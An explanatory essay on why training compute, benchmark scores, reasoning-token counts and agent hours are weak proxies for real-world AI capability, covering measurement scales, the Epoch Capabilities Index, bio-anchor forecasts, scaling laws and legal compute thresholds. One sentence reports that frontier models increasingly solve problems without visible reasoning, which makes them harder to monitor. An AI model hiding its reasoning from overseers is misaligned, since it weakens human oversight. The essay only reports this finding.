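# Why computation, task counts and benchmark scores are weak measures of what AI can do in practice

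## What is an AI capability, and why is it measured by proxies?

An AI capability is something an AI system can do under stated conditions, namely its tools, its budget and the amount of human help it gets. These conditions are part of the definition because they affect what the system can do. A model may fix a faulty program when it has a terminal and an hour of computing time, but fail when it has neither. Agents are models that use tools to act over many steps. Their performance depends as much on the scaffold (the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and working loop) as on the model, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab.

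Researchers cannot measure an AI capability directly. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to psychology, where researchers infer traits such as intelligence or extraversion from indirect signs. With AI, the signs are test results, logs of resource use and surveys of users. A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and most reports of AI progress consist of proxies.

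Resources, activity, scores on set tasks and results in use are four different quantities. For a learner driver, the resources are the money and fuel spent on lessons, the activity is the hours at the wheel, the score is the mark on the written theory test, and the result in use is driving to work every day without an accident. People easily confuse the four because they tend to rise together, but a learner can use a lot of fuel without improving, and many people with full marks on the theory test cannot park.

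For AI, the resources include the computation used to train a model (training compute). Activity covers the text a model writes while reasoning, the hours that agents run and the lines of code they produce. Scores come from benchmarks. Results in use include a report that the client accepts, or a program that still works a month later. Most people who ask what AI can do want to know about results in use, which take the longest to observe.

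### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that supported a levelling rod and served as the reference point for heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). GSM8K, a well-known example, contains school mathematics word problems, each with a reference answer. A model gets a point when its answer matches the reference exactly, and the headline number is the percentage of points won.

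*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of an average score of 79.8% in mathematics. This score is a poor predictor of which problems the system will solve, and even of its average on other mathematical benchmarks. It depends on the questions as much as on the system, so the same system would score lower on a harder set.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. It depends on the claim the test is used to support, so the same driving theory test has high construct validity for knowledge of traffic rules and much less for driving ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) finds the GSM8K benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, but less clearly valid when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

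Their main work was a review of the field, which began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 expert reviewers read what remained and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark. The reviewers recorded how each one defined the ability under test, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its claims.

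| What the reviewers recorded | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability under test | 78.2% |
| Relied on a contested definition (among those with a definition) | 47.8% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Took tasks only from datasets that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Took some tasks that way | a further 27.0% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
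| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. The shares are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, including some of the most cited.

Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by reading about them, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for analysis. They reasoned that two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and more similarly than tests of different abilities do. The second expectation mostly failed for capability benchmarks. A "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark often agreed about as well as two reasoning benchmarks did. In a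 comparison that covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

One of their cases is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. It includes questions such as which of two gym-goers, Maria or John, is strong, when the passage gives no way to know. A prejudiced model picks John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's ranking of models by accuracy is in fact closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

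A more charitable explanation of the result, which Desai and colleagues acknowledge, is that some general ability may raise nearly all scores at once and hide the differences between subjects. The research group Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks (1 would mean identical rankings). Some of that agreement is to be expected, since a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost anything. Still, a benchmark's label seems to be a poor guide to what it measures, although the ranking it produces often holds on other benchmarks.

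### Order without distance

Suppose a benchmark were perfectly valid. It would still have a problem with units. Measurement theory distinguishes scales by what their numbers support:

- An *ordinal* scale gives order only. Finishing places in a race are ordinal: second place may be a second behind first, or an hour.
- On an *interval* scale equal steps are equal amounts. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not "twice as hot" as 10, because the zero is arbitrary.
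- A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so that "twice as much" makes sense. Length is the obvious case.

A model that scores 40 on a benchmark has answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 20, but it doesn't necessarily have twice the ability, which is what we want to measure. Suppose a test has 20 easy questions, 60 of nearly the same medium difficulty and 20 hard ones, and a series of models improves in ability at a steady rate. Their scores would rise slowly to 20, jump to 80 as the models became able to answer the medium questions, and then rise slowly again. On a chart, this would look like a breakthrough followed by a slowdown. A different mix of questions would produce a different chart from the same models.

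A benchmark score can be written as $s = f(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the ability and $f$ is an increasing function of unknown shape. If model A outscores model B, then A has more of the ability. But $f$ may be steeper in some places than others, so a ten-point gap between low scores may not reflect the same difference in ability as a ten-point gap between high scores. Benchmarks can therefore rank models without showing how much better one is than another.

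This argument matters because many popular claims about AI are about amounts, such as that progress is speeding up, that a new release was a big jump, or that models are halfway to human level. Scores can rank models correctly as long as they rise with ability. Claims about amounts also require an almost linear relationship between scores and the ability to answer test questions, and another between that ability and performance on the work people care about. The argument doesn't apply when the measured quantity is itself what somebody wants, such as money earned or hours saved.

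*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and reports substantial measurement noise. This makes it unclear when a ranking reflects a real difference in capability, and a one-point lead may reflect none.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most developed attempt at a better scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges 41 benchmarks into a single number according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

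$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast the expected score rises with capability. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

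The procedure estimates all three quantities, including the capabilities and difficulties, by searching for the values that together best account for the observed scores. This is possible because the tests overlap in the models they cover. If an old model and a newer one were both scored on test X, and the newer one was also scored on test Y alongside the latest model, the two tests link the oldest and latest models even though those two have no test in common. Epoch AI then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

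The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses a real weakness of single benchmarks, which stop separating models once everyone scores near 100%. It is less clear whether its points are true units. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, a rise of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Linear growth in ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

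The equal steps come from the equation. With the S-shaped curve above, going from 50% to 80% on a benchmark counts as about the same gain in capability as going from 80% to 94%. If the curve were a straight line with flat ends, the second gain would be less than half the first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, reports that both shapes fit the data about equally well (they explain 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation), so the data don't show which spacing is right. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* says more generally that such measurement models are not interchangeable, because each builds in assumptions about the structure of ability.

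The choice of benchmarks probably doesn't matter much for the broad picture. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the index a hundred times, the estimated pace of progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year on the paper's original scale, around a central value of 0.55. Finer claims are less reliable. The same paper finds that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, shortly before models trained to reason at length appeared. That acceleration may well be real, but if the benchmarks introduced in those years leaned towards multi-step reasoning, or separated close rivals more sharply than older ones did, some of the measured acceleration would come from the tests. The paper's method for detecting accelerations also detected one in 38% of simulations that contained none.

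It is also unclear what the single number measures. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI finds that one dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and offers two explanations. One deep ability may drive performance on all tasks, or developers may train many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but how well a model could do a task that nobody trained it for would be quite different. Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the second explanation in a smaller dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out, because they are strong at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

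The index is thus better than single benchmarks for ordering models over long periods, but most of the objection about units still applies. It also has the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Ho and colleagues note that benchmarks often lack realism, and that scores depend on prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets that may differ from those in real products.

### Goodhart's law, and the case for proxies anyway

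"When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* credits this wording of Goodhart's law to the economist Charles Goodhart, though it is usually attributed to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. When a developer's reputation, funding or legal standing depends on a score, the developer works on whatever raises it, and some of that work does not improve the wider ability the score is meant to measure. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to do well on ARC-AGI.

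Ho and colleagues tried to measure the size of this effect by comparing benchmarks on which a major developer had published a result with benchmarks on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the usual pace, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that benchmark gains come mostly from gaming the tests, but it is mild because the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and a published score is a crude sign that the developer trained for the benchmark.

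People keep using proxies because the alternatives are slow and expensive. A developer can run a benchmark many times while a model is still in training, and anyone can test rival models on the same questions. Desai and colleagues used roughly 1,050 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H200 chips for their study of 53 models. Following 53 systems through months of real work would require employers willing to assign them that work and experts to judge the results, and developers would have replaced most of the models before the study ended.

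## What does the amount of computation tell us?

Long before large language models existed, forecasters used computation to predict when machines would match people. They estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then estimated when a computer that fast would become affordable.

The roboticist Hans Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his vision programs of the early 1970s ran far too slowly on his laboratory's mainframe, which persuaded him that AI was short of computing power. His adviser John McCarthy believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field was short of ideas.

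Moravec's later estimate, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, starts from the retina. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes $10^{14}$ (a hundred trillion) instructions a second. Moravec expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach that speed by about 2030. In the mid-1980s, he had estimated $10^{13}$ and expected a $10,000 machine to reach it by 2020 or 2030.

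In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs $10^{16}$ calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly predicted that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

Computation is now usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Moravec's hardware forecast did well. By 2020 a V100, a chip that cost about $10,000, could perform up to $10^{14}$ FLOP a second, according to Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). That is ten times what Moravec had forecast in the 1980s for that price. Kurzweil seems to have been too optimistic, since the same chip provides $10^{13}$ FLOP a second per $1,000, a thousandth of what he expected for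 2023.

Buying a V100 didn't give anyone a machine with human abilities, because the chip doesn't come with the necessary software. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this, and made separate arguments about where the software would come from. Estimates of the computation needed to match the brain are also very uncertain. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP a second is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance of needing more than $10^{21}$ at under 10%. Moravec's model of the retina only detects edges and motion, while a real retina also anticipates movement and adapts to the light. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual signals suggest that it needs at least 10,000 times as much computation as he estimated.

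### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

Modern AI systems get their software through training, and training a system means running it a great many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games of Go. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, therefore asked when somebody could afford to *train* a transformative model, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The main formula in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is

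$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the computation the model uses to process as much data as a person does in one second, which Cotra estimated at about $10^{16}$ FLOP. $H$ is the "effective horizon", or how many seconds' worth of that data it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. The last term is the number of horizons that training requires, which grows with the number of parameters $P$ (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Cotra was least sure of $H$, and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years.

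The formula covers four of Cotra's six "anchors", or guesses at what training would take. The other two count the brain's computation directly. Epoch AI summarises them as follows:

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
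| Brain-sized network, long horizon | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| All nervous systems over the course of evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the probability to the possibility that every anchor was too low. With projections of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress added, the model's probability of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as the median.

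That date now looks too late to most people who follow the subject. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the error mostly to one input. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she assumed that better algorithms would increase what each FLOP could achieve by about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. She had said that she spent the least time on this input, and her main source for it covered image classifiers. Computation adjusted for efficiency grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than 50,000 over a decade. The analyst John Crox put the observed rates into a later version of the model and got 2030.

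*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. The objection has some force, because the corrected date of 2030 still depends on anchors that span thirteen orders of magnitude. Alexander allows that their average may have been reasonable by luck. Still, Cotra was right that AI would improve largely through more computation, which many doubted in 2020.

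### Counting the operations in a training run

Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the computation in a training run: the parameters $N$ and the tokens $D$ (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) that the model reads. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter. This costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. The total is

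$$C \approx 6ND$$

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Training a model with 35 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes the same amount of computation as training one with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. But the smaller model is trained on twice as much text and takes about half as much computation to run, because each token it generates takes about 70 billion FLOP instead of 140 billion. The total also doesn't measure the quality of the text. Some designs use only part of the network for each token, and for those $N$, the parameter count, should include only the parameters in use.

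The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and reason better. The usual total includes the computation for both stages. Outsiders often don't know either amount, and Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (2025) leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because there is no estimate for them.

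### What scaling laws predict

Developers spend so much on computation partly because of scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. A common form is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of the model's average error at predicting the next token. $E$ is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable, and $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. More parameters or more text reduce the error, with diminishing returns. A developer can fit the curve to cheap runs and forecast the loss of an expensive one.

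The loss is an average over every token. If a model drafts a 1,000-token contract and gets everything right except the payment, its average error is tiny but the contract is useless. Even a multiple-choice exam score can't be derived directly from the loss, because it depends on how the model spreads its remaining probability over the particular wrong answers offered. A scaling law can therefore predict the loss very accurately and still leave open which jobs the model can do.

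### How closely scores follow computation

Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with training compute and release date. Newer models tend to use both more computation and better methods, so the correlation with compute doesn't show how much each contributed.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated how much training computation explains the variation in models' scores on one benchmark, the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. The study fitted the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to their training computation, release period and developer. Computation explained 32% of the variation across all the models, and 45% among models from ten major developers. Ten times the computation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50%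 to about 69%, or a score of 80% to about 90%.

Much of the remaining variation in performance was due to differences between individual models. Even after adjusting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much computation as models at the 90th percentile to perform equally well. So computation is a poor guide to which of two similar-sized models is better.

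Computation explains much more of the performance of the very best models, 80–90% by the paper's estimate. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used almost 5,000 times as much computation. Shared improvements in method over the same time were worth a factor of 7.5. A difference in computation that large is hard for anything else to outweigh, and this part of the analysis rests on only two models. The data also end before reasoning models were widespread.

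*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by holding the method fixed. It compares models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. In both families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This is decent evidence that computation causes some of the improvement, at least between models built in the same way.

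### What weakens the link

The amount of computation is a weaker guide when comparing models built in different ways. Denain finds that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones that used the same amount of computation.

**Algorithms.** Language models used to be built on a design called the LSTM, and almost all now use the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM for the same result at $10^{15}$ FLOP, and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extending the trend to $10^{23}$ FLOP gives a factor of over 20,000, but that is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, so the exact factor is unreliable. Most of the extrapolated gain comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data. Because the benefit grows with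 scale, some of what people call algorithmic progress may come from building bigger models.

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and at commonly estimated rates of progress it should be about a million times more efficient. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that much of it came from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to text that other models wrote, often aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well.

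Reasoning training uses trial and error on problems with checkable answers to teach a model to work through a problem before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 50% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH. OpenAI's o1, which probably started from GPT-4o, scored 77% and 95%. In 2025, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind guessed that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer on each question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

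In distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. Some of that saving appears only because the student's total usually leaves out the teacher's training. Distillation can give a smaller model an ability that a larger one already has, but it is less help to a developer who wants to go beyond the best teacher available.

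A trained model can perform better without further training if it uses more computation when it runs, called inference compute, or has access to tools. OpenAI's o3, for example, did significantly better with tools than without them, though the computation used to train it was the same in both cases.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In a 2026 article, Epoch AI also reports that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

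### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers summarise many of these improvements as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that this compute halved about every eight months, a factor of $2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$ a year. Later work, including Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper behind the Epoch index, mostly gives higher figures. The highest in the table below comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI.

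| Source | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, scored on a benchmark index | 6-fold; other methods give 10-fold and 20-fold |
| MIRI, 2025 | Models from 2023–2025, including post-training | 16-fold to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Overall judgement, including post-training | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |

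These estimates are less certain than they look in a table. A common method picks a capability level, finds the model that reaches it with the least computation at each date, and draws a line through the points, of which there are often only a handful. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million. Gaming of benchmarks would also inflate the estimates, though Epoch AI guesses that the effect is small.

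The estimates also measure how quickly models that use less computation catch up, which can happen faster than the best models improve. Mertens and colleagues found that the smallest model from a major developer to reach a low MMLU-Pro score needed 50 times less computation by the end of their period, while the best models were using thousands of times more. Better data and a stronger model to copy make catching up easier, but neither removes the need for large experiments to improve the best models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances, which found that the largest ones took a lot of computation to develop and validate.

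Epoch AI's best guess that the computation needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year seems reasonable, as long as any citation includes the uncertainty interval. Suppose a capability takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today. In three years it would take about $4 \times 10^{23}$ if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, $10^{22}$ at 10-fold, and less than $10^{20}$ at 60-fold. What a given amount of computation can do therefore depends on the year in which it was used.

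### Computation in the law

Legislators have nevertheless written computation thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example above falls a little below that threshold, and would exceed it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI set the threshold for reporting requirements at $10^{26}$. That order is no longer in force, but California adopted the same figure in the frontier AI law it passed in September 2025, and New York did the same in its RAISE Act that December.

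The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against such rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), where she asks whether a certain amount of computation marks a change in a model's risk. She concludes that the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Hooker led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, whose policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, recommends thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

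Events since 2024 have strengthened the objection. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below a threshold could match models above it by using a lot of inference compute. Legislators could try to count inference compute too, but then a model's legal status would depend on how each customer ran it. Epoch AI and its co-authors note that the count also leaves out reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. OpenAI researchers gave reward models part of the credit for their 2025 gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

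Defenders of compute thresholds usually have a more limited use in mind than critics assume. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler propose them as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, followed by capability tests. Computation suits that purpose because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test, and because outsiders can verify the amount. A company hiding a very large training run would also have to hide the data centre time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, which fits what Mertens and colleagues found at the frontier.

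A company could try to avoid a compute threshold through distillation, by training a large model and selling a small copy that stays under the limit. The law firm Fenwick thinks in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that this may fail in the EU, because Article 51 of the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by other evidence, including benchmarks.

Hooker's objection is strongest against a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe, while Heim and Koessler's defence works best when the threshold is used to spot the next unusually powerful model. A fixed threshold gets worse for both uses over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed $10^{26}$, so the threshold will catch many models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising it would shorten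 the list. But if the worry is a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less computation to train, and regulators would have even more models to examine. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and computation thresholds no longer work.

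## What do counts of reasoning, agent hours and code tell us?

Once a model has been trained and people are using it, companies can count its activity. They now publish these counts as signs of progress, often with warnings about how to read them.

### Reasoning tokens

Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model writes while working towards an answer. Their number is a rough measure of how much inference compute the model used on a question. Using more usually raises scores, because the model can break a problem into parts, write down results it needs later, and go back when it finds a mistake.

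According to the AI evaluation group METR (2026), many studies find a roughly log-linear relationship between the score $s$ and the amount spent $x$:

$$s = a + b \log_{10} x$$

Each tenfold increase in tokens then adds the same number of points, $b$. If $b$ is 10, going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 adds 10 points for 9,000 extra tokens, and the next 10 points take another 90,000. Scores also can't keep rising this way, since they can't exceed 100%. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* plots benchmark scores against tokens used and finds that performance levels off past a certain number. That chart compares different models, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when one model thinks for longer. But we would expect a plateau if extra thinking mostly helps with questions the model could nearly answer anyway. More steps may not supply a fact or method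 that the model lacks.

A high token count can also just mean that the task was large. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a software project takes at least as many tokens as a concise version of its code. A program of 10,000 lines takes more tokens than one of 100, even if no line is harder to write. To learn whether longer thinking helps, researchers have to vary the number of tokens used on the same task. As an illustration, the post suggests that eight times the inference compute might double a model's time horizon on tasks that are easy to check.

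Longer reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) compared models' accuracy at different reasoning lengths, and counted a decline only if accuracy changed by more than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high with extended reasoning, so the researchers built five tasks meant to bring out failures and added 15 safety-related tasks from earlier work. Some of the questions are very easy, such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but include irrelevant details. The Claude models of the time became more distracted by these details the longer they reasoned. Because the researchers designed the tasks to bring out failures, the results don't show how often longer reasoning makes answers worse in ordinary use.

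*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found a similar problem in models that answer questions about sound. Without extra training, the model's performance collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. With standard reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), results were erratic and longer reasoning brought no clear benefit. The researchers then rewarded good reasoning steps and penalised overthinking, and accuracy peaked at 77.1% with 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning (a sentence or two). So the problem seems to depend on how developers train a model, and the declines measured in 2025 may not occur in current models.

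A count of written reasoning also leaves out some of the work a model does. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) finds that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Performance plotted against inference compute

If a score depends on how much a model spends, the score means little without the budget. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed in 2026 that developers plot performance against inference compute instead of giving one number. Suppose two imaginary models have these success rates on the same tasks:

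| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 35% |
| $10 | 55% | 55% |
| $100 | 57% | 75% |

A would correctly rank well ahead of B on a benchmark with a $1 budget, and well behind it on one with a $100 budget. A company that answers millions of simple customer questions should probably choose A, while a laboratory with one valuable problem should choose B.

Such curves let us compare models' scores at a fixed budget, as most benchmarks do, or compare the budget each model needs to reach a fixed score. The second comparison is useful for tracking falling prices but leaves out any model that never reaches that score. METR sees some evidence that new models stand out mainly at high budgets, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached however much was spent.

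The curves can also include people. METR thinks that on most tasks agents beat people when the budget is small and lose to them when it is large, because people gain more from extra time and money. The budget at which the two perform equally well, which METR calls the "expenditure horizon", is a measure of the agent's ability. If an agent beats people at every budget, the horizon has no finite value.

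The token budget can determine whether a test works. In one evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens because without the limit they succeeded too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon.

The main drawback of full curves is their cost. Brown, quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise, notes that an accurate evaluation can require dozens of queries on hundreds of problems. With 30 attempts at each of 200 problems, finding out what a model can do with $1 million per attempt would cost $6 billion. Evaluators can instead measure performance at low budgets and extrapolate, but this is risky if the curve flattens or if a new model outperforms others only at high budgets.

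### Agent hours and spending

When models work as agents, companies can count their activity in hours and dollars. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) gives both for the company's own research staff. By mid-August, researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time. At the API prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000.

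The figure of 3.1 measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day and explains that the total includes subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a job. If a researcher has four agents each spend an hour on the same repair and keeps one result, the count is four hours. If a new model does the same repair in ten minutes, the count falls.

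Spending is a slightly better measure because it gives more weight to expensive models. Chips are also scarce inside an AI company, so heavy use suggests that somebody there thinks it is worthwhile. But researchers don't personally pay for the agents, and the API price isn't what the computation costs OpenAI. A cut in the API price would lower the spending figure without changing the work.

These counts have grown very fast. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, find that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. By November, researchers' use had reached up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Emberson estimates that this use, valued at API prices, has recently doubled roughly every month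 (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). A year at that pace would multiply it by about 4,000, and it is hard to imagine research progress growing as much.

In its September report, OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably lag behind these measures, because research has many bottlenecks. As agents take over the parts that are easy to automate, the remaining parts take up more of researchers' time, and experiments still need chips. For example, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computation had also grown. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output.

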